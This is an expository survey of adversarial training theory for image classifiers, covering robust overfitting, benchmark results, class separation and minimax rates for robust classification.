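# Generalization guarantees for adversarial training: why clean accuracy is good while a robust generalization gap remains

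## Adversarial training and the pattern to be explained

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples during training and fits the network to them.

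With adversarial training, a large enough network learns to resist nearly every attack on its training images, and it also labels new, untouched images well. On a standard benchmark, however, it mislabels about half of the new images that an attacker has perturbed. It is not obvious why a network should succeed at the first two tasks and fail at the last.

### Clean error and robust error

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns a label to an input $x$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072. Examples are pairs $(x, y)$ drawn at random from an unknown distribution, where $y$ is the correct label for $x$. The training set holds $n$ examples. Most of the theory treats two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and uses the sign of the network's output as the predicted label.

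The clean error is the probability of a mistake on an unperturbed input:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y\big].$$

Clean accuracy is one minus this. In the adversarial setting, an attacker can replace $x$ with any $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of it, where $\delta$ is called the perturbation radius. The meaning of $\delta$ depends on the norm, which is the way distance is measured. Most experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. A radius of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other common choice is $\ell_2$, ordinary Euclidean length.

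The robust test error is the probability that the attacker can succeed:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \delta\big].$$

The robust training error $\hat R_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is the fraction of the $n$ training examples for which $f$ misclassifies at least one point in the $\delta$-ball around the image. The ball includes the original image, so robust error is never smaller than clean error on the same data.

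Experimenters cannot search the whole perturbation ball for a large network, so they run an attack and measure how often it succeeds. A published robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and a stronger attack can give a higher estimate.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \delta} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big).$$

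Here $\ell$ is the training loss, a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the input near $x_i$ with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even on those inputs.

The inner problem has no exact solution for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in the $\ell_\infty$ case runs as follows:

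1. Start from a random point within $\delta$ of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel hurts the network most.
3. Move every coordinate a fixed small step in the harmful direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip any coordinate that has strayed more than $\delta$ from its original value, then repeat from step 2.

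A common setting is 10 steps of size 2/255 with a radius of 8/255, which lets a coordinate travel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed images and computes new perturbations for the next batch, since the old ones were tuned to the old weights. These attacks make training slow. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robust training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed an epoch (one pass through the training data) at 3 seconds for ordinary training and 30 for PGD training of the same network.

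### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The reference measurements come from Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radius of 8/255. Their main network was a Wide ResNet, a common image architecture, with 28 layers and a width factor of 10. At the end of training, its test error was 13.4% on unmodified images (clean error) and 51.4% on adversarially perturbed ones (robust error).

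Robust accuracy was much higher on the training images. Rice and colleagues found that Wide ResNets reach robust interpolation, fitting the perturbed training set almost completely, at a width factor of 5. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) reports a robust training accuracy of 99.57% for a 34-layer network of width factor 10, yet the same kind of attack still succeeded on about half of the new images.

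The final network was also less robust than an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Rice and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epoch 100, and shortly afterwards robust test error dipped to 43.2%. It then climbed by 8.2 points over the rest of the run, while robust training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. Clean error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end.

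This was surprising because training ordinary deep networks longer usually helps or does no harm. Robust test error also rose on other datasets. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it went from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has much larger images, further training of a released model at radius 4/255 raised robust error from 62.7% to 85.5% and clean error from 37.0% to 50.5%, though both final figures varied widely from epoch to epoch. The pattern of steady clean accuracy and falling robust accuracy therefore appeared on CIFAR and SVHN but not in the ImageNet experiment.

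The remedy that worked was early stopping, an old and simple method that tracks the error on held-out data and keeps the checkpoint where it is lowest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and, with a smaller network (a ResNet-18), got a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the checkpoint with the test set itself gave 46.7%, so the small validation set worked almost as well. Cutout and mixup, two ways of altering training images to discourage memorizing, ended at 48.8% and 49.1% when run to convergence. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, did clearly better, at 40.2%.

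Early stopping also eliminated the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust error, had reported 43.4% robust test error. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% when they stopped plain PGD training early and tested it with the same attack on the same architecture.

But early stopping leaves most of the problem in place. At its best checkpoint, the main network still misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images but only 13.9% of clean ones. The robust error present before the late rise must have a different cause from the rise itself.

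### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. In April 2026, a network from 2024 still ranked first in its CIFAR-10 table at radius 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, also ranks the same group's network first. An ensemble with 68.06% robust accuracy had the highest clean accuracy in the table, 95.23%. The ordinary network listed for comparison had slightly lower clean accuracy, 94.78%, and 0.0% robust accuracy.

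Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. MeanSparse, a rival entry that modifies an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. A stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has shrunk but persists. The 2018 network that established PGD training has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, a gap of 43 points, compared with 20 for the current leader. Much of the improvement came with more data. The leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the original training set has 50,000 real ones. Accuracies have changed less at a more ordinary scale. For a recent add-on defence on a 34-layer Wide ResNet, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 84% to 86% clean accuracy and 48% to 50% accuracy under the harshest attack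 in the comparison.

Perfect robust accuracy may be the wrong target at this radius. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling experiments in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. If so, the benchmark itself accounts for a few points of the remaining error, but a good part of the leading model's 26% robust error is still unexplained.

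Adversarially trained networks have high clean accuracy, but it is lower than that of ordinary networks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 defended networks in this table with ordinary ones. The defended networks averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. Even the ten most robust networks averaged 5.85 points less than the best ordinary classifier.

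### Three quantities that papers confuse

The leaderboard has no column for robust accuracy on training data. It can therefore show that robust test error exceeds clean test error, but not that robust test error exceeds robust training error. These are different facts, and the literature is careless about them. Three quantities need separate names:

- The **robust generalization gap** is robust test error minus robust training error. It compares new images with training images, both under attack.
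- The **clean–robust gap** is robust test error minus clean test error. It compares attacked with untouched copies of the same new images.
- **Robust overfitting** is the rise of robust test error late in training while robust training error still falls. Measuring it takes two moments of one training run.

Li and Li, for instance, say the robust generalization gap is "also called" robust overfitting and cite Rice and colleagues, who used that term for the rise in robust test error late in training. A theorem about one of these quantities may have no bearing on another.

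For example, the final network of Rice and colleagues had 86.6% clean test accuracy, 48.6% robust test accuracy, and close to 100% robust training accuracy. The table compares it with a ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD on the same data, evaluated with a 20-step PGD attack.

| | Rice and colleagues, Wide ResNet | Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy | 86.6% | 83.83% |
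| Robust test accuracy | 48.6% | 49.46% |
| Robust training accuracy | near 100% | 74.48% |
| Robust generalization gap | roughly 50 points | 25.02 points |
| Clean–robust gap | 38.0 points | 34.37 points |
| Robust overfitting | 8.2 points | unknown without an earlier checkpoint |

The two networks are within a point of each other in accuracy on attacked test images, yet one has twice the robust generalization gap of the other. The difference comes from how completely each fitted its training set. A small robust generalization gap therefore doesn't show that a network is robust. Zhang and colleagues also tested an undefended network, which is the extreme case. It had 94.85% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy on both training and test images, so its robust generalization gap was zero and its clean–robust gap was almost 95 points.

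Early stopping changes the three quantities by different amounts. At the Wide ResNet's best checkpoint, robust overfitting is zero by definition, but the clean–robust gap is still 29.3 points. The robust generalization gap is smaller there because robust test error is lower and robust training error is higher. Rice and colleagues observed this higher training error at every network width they tried.

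### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. In the robust setting a typical one has this form: with probability at least $1 - \eta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{rob}}(f) + B$$

for every classifier $f$ in some class, such as all networks of a given size. The term $B$ depends on $n$, on the class, on $\delta$ and on $\eta$, and in the useful cases it shrinks as $n$ grows.

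The guarantee is probabilistic because the training set is random. An unlucky draw might contain only unrepresentative images, and a theorem can't rule this out; it can only show that the chance $\eta$ is small. "With high probability" means that the chance of failure is small, and often that it goes to zero as the problem grows, which theorists write as "with probability at least $1 - o(1)$".

That notation recurs throughout the theory. A quantity is $o(1)$ if it tends to zero as some size parameter goes to infinity, as $1/\sqrt d$ does when the dimension $d$ grows. It is $\Omega(1)$ if it stays above some fixed positive constant once the parameter is large enough, as $0.1 + 1/d$ does. Both terms describe behavior over a sequence of ever larger problems, so neither applies to the error of a single network on CIFAR-10, and deciding how well such a theorem matches an experiment always requires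 judgement.

The inequality above is an upper bound, so it cannot show that a gap exists. If a network has zero robust training error and a theorem gives $B = 0.6$, then its robust test error is at most 60%. That is consistent with a robust test error of 51% or of 0%. If $B$ is 1 or more, the bound holds for every classifier.

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap that grows with the number of training steps, and they argue that adding a suitable penalty to the training loss can make the bound smaller. They use this to explain why plain PGD training had the largest gap of the six adversarial methods they tested, 25.02 points against 8.44 to 17.4 for the others. The theorem is compatible with this measured ordering, but it would be just as compatible with the reverse, because a method with a larger upper bound can still have a smaller gap.

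Proving that a gap must appear requires a guarantee that robust training error is small and a lower bound showing that robust test error is at least some constant. Such lower bounds are limited by the classifiers and data distributions they cover. They may apply to every classifier of a certain size, or only to the one that a particular training procedure reaches. Some are proved for one specially built distribution, and even a bound for a worst-case distribution is weak evidence about CIFAR-10 unless that distribution captures something real images share.

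### The CGRO classifier

Li and Li turned the pattern into a definition. They call a classifier $f$ a CGRO classifier, for "clean generalization and robust overfitting", if

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) = o(1), \qquad \hat R_{\text{rob}}(f) = o(1), \qquad R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Omega(1),$$

with the limits taken as the input dimension $d$ grows. In words, clean test error vanishes, robust training error vanishes, and robust test error does not. Despite the name, nothing in the definition refers to time. It describes a robust generalization gap and a clean–robust gap at one moment, and a classifier can meet it without ever having been better at an earlier epoch.

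A full explanation must account for low clean test error, low robust training error and high robust test error in the same classifier, because any two of these are easy to get without the third. An undefended network has low clean test error and high robust test error, but its robust training error is also high. A lookup table that gives the right label throughout the $\delta$-ball around each training image (robust memorization) and guesses everywhere else has low robust training error and high robust test error, but its clean test error is also high. A classifier with low clean test error and low robust training error might be robust, which is what adversarial training was meant to produce. Such a classifier can exist only if the classes lie more than $2\delta$ apart; otherwise, high robust test error needs no further explanation.

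Real networks fit the definition of a CGRO classifier only approximately. On CIFAR-10, clean error is 6% for the best defended network and 13% for the 2020 Wide ResNet, and attacks still succeeded on a quarter of the training images for the ResNet-18 in the table. A theorem that yields a CGRO classifier therefore explains an idealized version of this behaviour, and large networks trained for a long time on a fixed set of images come closest to it.

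## Class separation and the inputs near the decision boundary

Whether a robust classifier exists at a given radius depends only on the data distribution. If some cat pictures have nearly the same pixel values as some dog pictures, an attacker can turn one into the other, and every classifier will fail on some of them.

Papers on the subject use the word "margin" for three different things:

- Class separation is the smallest distance between inputs of different classes. It is a property of the data.
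- The distance from an input to the decision boundary, the set of points where a classifier's predicted label changes, depends on the classifier too. A correctly labelled input withstands every attack if this distance exceeds δ.
- The margin exponent κ is not a distance in input space. It describes how rarely an input has a label that is close to a coin toss.

When classes are widely separated, a decision boundary can stay far from all the data, but a classifier's actual boundary can still lie very close to an image.

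### Why separation must exceed 2δ

Suppose an input $a$ of class $+1$ and an input $b$ of class $-1$ are at most $2\delta$ apart. Their midpoint is within $\delta$ of both. A classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for either $a$ or $b$, so an attacker can cause an error on one of them by moving it to the midpoint. A single pair of inputs may have probability zero and so add nothing to the robust error. But if $a$ and $b$ are strictly less than $2\delta$ apart, the midpoint is also within $\delta$ of every input in a small neighbourhood of each. Robust error is then at least the probability of the less likely neighbourhood.

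Counting such pairs gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, quote a general formula that they credit to Pydi and Jog. For two equally common classes it reduces to

$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \tfrac12 \max_{\pi} \Pr_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\big[\|a-b\|\le 2\delta\big],$$

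where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other. If the best pairing puts 10% of the pairs within $2\delta$, every classifier has at least 5% robust error, because it loses one member of each close pair.

When no such pairs exist, there is a simple robust classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, build it from distances. Let $A$ be the set of inputs labelled $+1$ and $B$ the set labelled $-1$, and let them lie at least $2\rho$ apart, with $\rho > \delta$. Write $p = d(x,A)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $A$, and $q = d(x,B)$ likewise. The classifier is the sign of

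$$f^*(x) = \frac{q-p}{p+q} = 1 - \frac{2p}{p+q}.$$

This score is $+1$ on $A$, $-1$ on $B$ and 0 wherever the two sets are equally far away. Going from $A$ to $B$ by way of $x$ covers a distance of $p+q$, so $p + q \ge 2\rho$ at every point. If an attacker moves an input of $A$ by at most $\delta$ to a new point $x'$, then $p \le \delta$ there, and

$$f^*(x') \ge 1 - \frac{2\delta}{2\rho} = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\rho} > 0.$$

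The perturbation does not change the label. The same argument works for $B$ with the signs reversed, so $f^*$ has zero robust error for any probabilities on the two sets.

The score also changes slowly. Moving $x$ by a distance $t$ changes $p$ and $q$ to some $p'$ and $q'$, each by at most $t$. Since $pq' - p'q = p(q'-q) + q(p-p')$, which is at most $(p+q)\,t$ in size,

$$|f^*(x)-f^*(x')| = \frac{2\,|pq'-p'q|}{(p+q)(p'+q')} \le \frac{2t}{p'+q'} \le \frac{t}{\rho}.$$

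A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its output changes by at most $K$ times the distance between inputs, so $f^*$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/\rho$. A robust classifier can therefore be flatter when the classes are further apart.

This proves little more than that $f^*$ exists. Computing $f^*$ requires the distance from $x$ to every possible input of each class, but a learner has only $n$ of these inputs. A neural network may also need to be exponentially large in $d$ to represent such a function.

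### The separation of image datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured class separation on four image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet). They computed the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label, and recorded the smallest of these distances for each dataset. They did the same for the distances from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

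| Dataset | Typical δ | 2δ | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair ÷ 2δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

These distances are between two images, each of which an attacker can move by $\delta$, so they should be compared with $2\delta$. Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the typical radius, which makes the room for a robust classifier look twice as large as it is. The separation still exceeds $2\delta$ on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images from different classes differs by 54 steps on the 0–255 colour scale in at least one coordinate, and an attacker who moves both images towards each other can cover 16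 steps. The margin is much smaller on SVHN, where the closest pair differs by 24 steps and the attacker can also cover 16.

The classes in SVHN are separated only if a few training images are removed. Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257, including two copies of one picture, labelled "one" and "five". Restricted ImageNet had three such duplicates, each labelled both cat and dog, and two very noisy images. Strictly, both datasets therefore have zero separation, even though a few bad labels hardly affect the achievable robust error. This is a weakness of defining separation by the single closest pair.

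The separation measured in a finite sample is an upper limit on the separation of the underlying distribution, because new images can add closer pairs but cannot remove existing ones. For CIFAR-10, that limit is 0.212. The test set also limits how common close pairs are likely to be. None of its 10,000 images came within $2\delta$ of a differently labelled training image. If more than 3 in 10,000 new images did, a test set with none would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, and uncollected images from other classes may be closer. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on such test sets.

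Attacked images that also fool people are some evidence against class separation. If an attacked image of a cat really looks like a dog, and could occur in the data with the label "dog", then the two classes are within $\delta$ of each other at that point.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the closest training pair was 0.125 apart and the closest test–training pair 0.098, still well above 0.063. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. So a perfectly robust classifier exists for these images even with random labels, which nobody could learn to predict on new images. At this radius, the measured separation mostly reflects how sparsely 60,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions.

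### Existence is not learnability

Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle and that current training methods are why networks don't achieve both. As evidence, they trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with access to the test images, and it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. Without the test images, the same method and architecture reached 83.87% clean and 41.75% robust accuracy. The first result shows that an ordinary network can robustly memorize the test images along with the training images, which is much weaker than being robust on the distribution.

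Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the robust generalization gap of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training, dropout reduced the gap from 49.94 to 44.05 points, but robust test accuracy fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. These results give some support to the view that the training methods are responsible for the gap, though most of it remained in both cases.

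*No Free Robustness*, a theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), shows that better methods may not be enough. For any dataset size there is a family of distributions with these properties:

1. Every distribution in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. One learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every distribution in the family.
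3. Every learning algorithm has robust accuracy below 51%, on average over the family and the training sets.

In the construction, the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so clean classification is trivial. An attacker must be able to flip that sign on many inputs, or this rule would be robust too. A robust classifier has to use other information, which varies between distributions and cannot be learned from the training set. The family of distributions depends on the dataset size, so the theorem does not rule out that a larger sample would be enough for any given family. It does show that robust accuracy is not necessarily learnable when a robust classifier exists and clean accuracy is easy.

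### Robust error as clean error plus a boundary term

Real classes may touch or overlap, and some images have no clear label. Robust error still splits into two parts without any assumption about separation. An attacker succeeds on an input either because the classifier already mislabels it, or because the classifier labels it correctly and some point within $\delta$ gets a different label. These cases exclude each other, so

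$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{clean}}(f) + \Pr\big[f(X) = Y \text{ and } f(x') \ne f(X) \text{ for some } \|x'-X\|\le\delta\big].$$

The added term equals the gap between clean and robust accuracy. For the final Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues, this gap was 38 percentage points, so at least 38% of test images were correctly labelled but close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the predicted label.

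Low clean error puts almost no limit on this term. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all with the label $+1$, and an attacker can move each input by up to $\delta = 0.01$. Suppose also that a classifier answers $+1$ everywhere except on 50 strips of width 0.00001, centred at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99. Its clean error is 0.05%, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within 0.01 of a strip. Making the strips thinner brings the clean error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the robust error.

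Adversarial training would soon expose the strips in one dimension, because the $\delta$-balls around a few hundred training examples cover the whole interval. But in 3,072 dimensions the balls around 50,000 images fill almost none of the unit cube, so a boundary can lie outside them and still be close to new images.

Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write the boundary term as $\delta$ times a perimeter that weights each stretch of the decision boundary by the density of data beside it. As $\delta$ shrinks, this perimeter approaches the ordinary perimeter with the same kind of weights. A robust classifier therefore has to keep its boundary short or run it through regions with little data. The 50 strips instead add a hundred boundary points in the middle of the data.

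### Smoothness, ambiguity and density

How small can the boundary term be when the classes touch? Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, answer this for $\ell_2$ attacks on inputs in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Their central object is the label probability

$$\eta(x) = \Pr[Y = +1 \mid X = x].$$

The Bayes classifier predicts $+1$ wherever $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$ and has the lowest possible clean error, $R^*$. The clean excess of a classifier is $\mathcal E_0(f) = R_{\text{clean}}(f) - R^*$, and its robust excess is $\mathcal E_\delta(f) = R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*$. Both subtract $R^*$, so the robust excess includes any added error that even an ideal classifier would have under attack.

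Their theorem rests on four assumptions.

The smoothness assumption prevents the label probability $\eta$ from changing abruptly. When the smoothness $\beta$ is at most 1, moving a distance $t$ along a coordinate changes $\eta$ by at most a constant times $t^{\beta}$. Smoothness 1 is the Lipschitz condition, and larger values also restrict the derivatives. Each coordinate $j$ can have its own smoothness $\beta_j$. The rates depend on the smallest of these, $\beta_-$, and on their harmonic mean, $\bar\beta$.

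*Margin.* Ambiguous inputs are rare, to a degree set by the margin exponent κ:

$$\Pr\big[|\eta(X) - \tfrac12| \le t\big] \le C\,t^{\kappa} \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

For inputs distributed uniformly over $[0,1]$, if the label probability $\eta$ rises linearly from 0 to 1, then κ = 1 and 2% of inputs have $\eta$ between 0.49 and 0.51. One of the paper's simulations uses $\eta(x) = \frac12 + \frac14(2x-1)|2x-1|$, which flattens out as it crosses one half. Here κ = 1/2, and 20% of inputs have $\eta$ in that range.

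The probability density of the inputs lies between two positive constants over the whole cube. Every region contains some data, so there is no empty gap between classes.

The exponents satisfy $\kappa\bar\beta \le d$ and $\kappa\min(1,\beta_+) \le 1$, where $\beta_+$ is the largest smoothness. If $\eta$ is Lipschitz and crosses one half, it must pass through the nearby values, and the inputs where it is within $t$ of one half have probability at least of order $t$, so κ cannot exceed 1. With equal smoothness in every coordinate, a larger κ than the second condition allows would mean that $\eta$ never crosses one half, and predicting a single label everywhere would be optimal at any radius.

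To get sharp results, Zhang, Peng and Yang replace the boundary term of the exact split with a slightly larger one,

$$B_\delta(f) = \Pr\big[f(x') \ne f(X) \text{ for some } \|x'-X\|\le\delta\big],$$

which also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They show that

$$\tfrac12\big\{\mathcal E_0(f) + B_\delta(f)\big\} \;\le\; \mathcal E_\delta(f) \;\le\; \mathcal E_0(f) + B_\delta(f).$$

The proof proceeds one input $x$ at a time. Let $m = |\eta(x) - \frac12|$. If $f$ gives one label throughout the ball around $x$, the attack cannot change the prediction, so the robust excess at $x$ equals the clean excess, which is $2m$ if $f$ disagrees with the Bayes classifier and 0 if it agrees. If $f$ gives both labels in the ball, the attacker can cause an error whatever the true label is. The robust error at $x$ is then 1 and the Bayes classifier's error is $\frac12 - m$, so the excess is $\frac12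 + m$, which lies between one half and one. The two inequalities hold at $x$ in both cases, and averaging over inputs gives the result.

$B_\delta$ depends only on where the classifier's decision boundary lies and how much data is near it, not on the labels, so the same quantity can be used in both upper and lower bounds.

### The best possible rate and the cost of the attack

A minimax rate is the error of the best learning method on the least favourable distribution in a class. For the class just described, Zhang, Peng and Yang find that the expected robust excess has the order

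$$n^{-\frac{\bar\beta(1+\kappa)}{2\bar\beta+d}} + \psi(\delta).$$

The term in $n$ is the known rate for ordinary classification. The attack term is

$$\psi(\delta) = \begin{cases}\delta^{\,\beta_-(1+\kappa)/(\beta_-+1)} & \text{if } \kappa\beta_-<1,\\[2pt] \delta\log(e/\delta) & \text{if } \kappa\beta_-=1 \text{ and } \beta_->1,\\[2pt] \delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

These are orders of magnitude with constants left out. When $\kappa\beta_- > 1$, the attack term is proportional to the radius $\delta$, as one would expect from a boundary of fixed length. When $\kappa\beta_- < 1$, it is a fractional power of $\delta$, which is much larger than $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

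If the smoothness is 1 and κ = 1/2, the exponent is $1 \times 1.5 / 2 = 0.75$. At radius $\delta = 0.01$, the attack term is then about 0.032, three times the radius. At $\delta = 0.0001$, it is 0.001, ten times the radius. Halving the radius reduces the attack term by only 41%.

The attack term depends on the least smooth coordinate, because the attacker chooses the direction. If $\eta$ is rough in one coordinate and very smooth in all the others, the smooth coordinates make learning faster but don't change the order of the attack term.

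More data does not remove the attack term either. For the least favourable distribution, it stays at order $\psi(\delta)$ even for a learner that has the exact distribution. The term is therefore part of the clean–robust gap. It cannot explain a robust generalization gap, because such a learner's training and test errors coincide with unlimited data. Robust training error also could not be near zero in that limit, because differently labelled training examples would lie within $2\delta$ of each other. The CIFAR-10 network with 99.57% robust training accuracy is far from that situation.

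### Erase a small region or pay for its boundary

The fractional power comes from a choice that every classifier must make. If $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta$, then within one stretch of input space it can be above one half by order $h^{\beta}$ on a piece of width $h$ and below one half by the same order on another piece of width $h$.

A classifier can erase the distinction and predict one label along the whole stretch. It then disagrees with the Bayes classifier on one of the pieces, and the clean excess is of order $h^{\beta} \times h = h^{\beta+1}$. Or it can retain the distinction and change its label somewhere along the stretch. Inputs near the change are then open to attack, at a cost of order $\delta$. Either way it pays at least the smaller of $h^{\beta+1}$ and $\delta$. Erasing is cheaper for narrow pieces and retaining for wide ones, with the break-even at

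$$h = \delta^{1/(\beta+1)}.$$

The margin condition limits how many such stretches a distribution can have. If there are $M$ of them, inputs with $\eta$ within order $h^{\beta}$ of one half have total probability of order $Mh$, which must not exceed order $h^{\kappa\beta}$. So $M$ can be as large as $h^{\kappa\beta-1}$. When $\kappa\beta < 1$, this number grows as $h$ shrinks. The total cost at the break-even width is

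$$M\delta = \delta\cdot\delta^{\frac{\kappa\beta-1}{\beta+1}} = \delta^{\frac{\beta(1+\kappa)}{\beta+1}},$$

which is the attack term. With smoothness 1, κ = 1/2 and $\delta = 0.01$, the break-even width is 0.1, about three stretches fit, and each costs 0.01. A smaller radius makes it worthwhile to retain finer distinctions, and there can be more of those, so the cost falls more slowly than the radius.

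The method that attains this rate erases narrow regions by construction. It cuts the cube into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box, and predicts $+1$ where the polynomial is at least one half. With equal smoothness in all coordinates, the best box width is the larger of $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, which suits ordinary classification, and $\delta^{1/(\beta+1)}$, the break-even width. In the example, the boxes should be at least 0.1 wide, ten times the attack radius. A version called ALPHA chooses the widths by measuring robust error on held-out data, and it reaches the same rate even when the smoothness is unknown, if $\kappa\bar\beta < d$.

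Zhang, Peng and Yang cite a 2021 result by Xing and colleagues for attackers who choose their perturbations without regard to the fitted classifier, either at random or using the true $\eta$. For these attackers, the attack term is $\delta^{\beta(1+\kappa)}$, which in the example is 0.001 instead of 0.032. Most of the 0.032 therefore comes from the attacker knowing where the fitted boundary is.

The other comparison is with regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measure the largest prediction error anywhere in the input space and show that an attack adds to this error a term on the order of the true function's largest variation within the attacker's reach. For a Lipschitz function, this term is at most proportional to $\delta$. A small shift in the input therefore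 changes a smooth numerical prediction only slightly, whereas it can change a class label completely.

### Trade-offs between clean and robust error

Erasing small regions lowers robust error and raises clean error, so a classifier that is best for one may not be best for the other. The best-known argument for such a trade-off is a 2019 example by Tsipras and colleagues. The first feature of each input equals the label except with small probability. The other $d-1$ features are Gaussian, with mean $r$ for one class and $-r$ for the other. Each predicts the label only weakly, but together they predict it better than the first feature alone. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by $2r$ can turn the weak features of one class into those of the other, so a classifier accurate enough that it must rely on them is easy to fool.

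Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not separated. The first feature sometimes disagrees with the label and the Gaussian features are unbounded, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. The proof also needs a radius of at least $2r$. They infer that the trade-off on real images is not intrinsic. That inference is only as reliable as the separation measurements it uses, but the example does depend on overlapping classes.

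Zhang, Peng and Yang replace the single example with a curve. They ask for the lowest robust excess among learning methods whose expected clean excess never exceeds a budget $\varepsilon$. For $\beta_- \le 1$ and $\kappa\beta_- < 1$, and a budget no smaller than the ordinary minimax rate allows, the attack term becomes

$$\begin{cases}\delta^{\kappa\beta_-} & \text{if } \varepsilon \le \delta^{\beta_-(1+\kappa)},\\[2pt] \delta\,\varepsilon^{-\frac{1-\kappa\beta_-}{\beta_-(1+\kappa)}} & \text{if } \delta^{\beta_-(1+\kappa)} < \varepsilon \le \delta^{\beta_-(1+\kappa)/(\beta_-+1)},\\[2pt] \delta^{\beta_-(1+\kappa)/(\beta_-+1)} & \text{for larger } \varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

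A learner with the smallest budgets for clean errors must follow the Bayes classifier closely. An attacker can flip the Bayes classifier's label only at inputs where $\eta$ is within order $\delta^{\beta_-}$ of one half, and by the margin condition these have probability at most of order $\delta^{\kappa\beta_-}$. A larger budget lets the learner erase wider regions, which leaves fewer boundaries to attack. Beyond the last threshold, no regions worth erasing remain, so further clean errors don't improve robustness.

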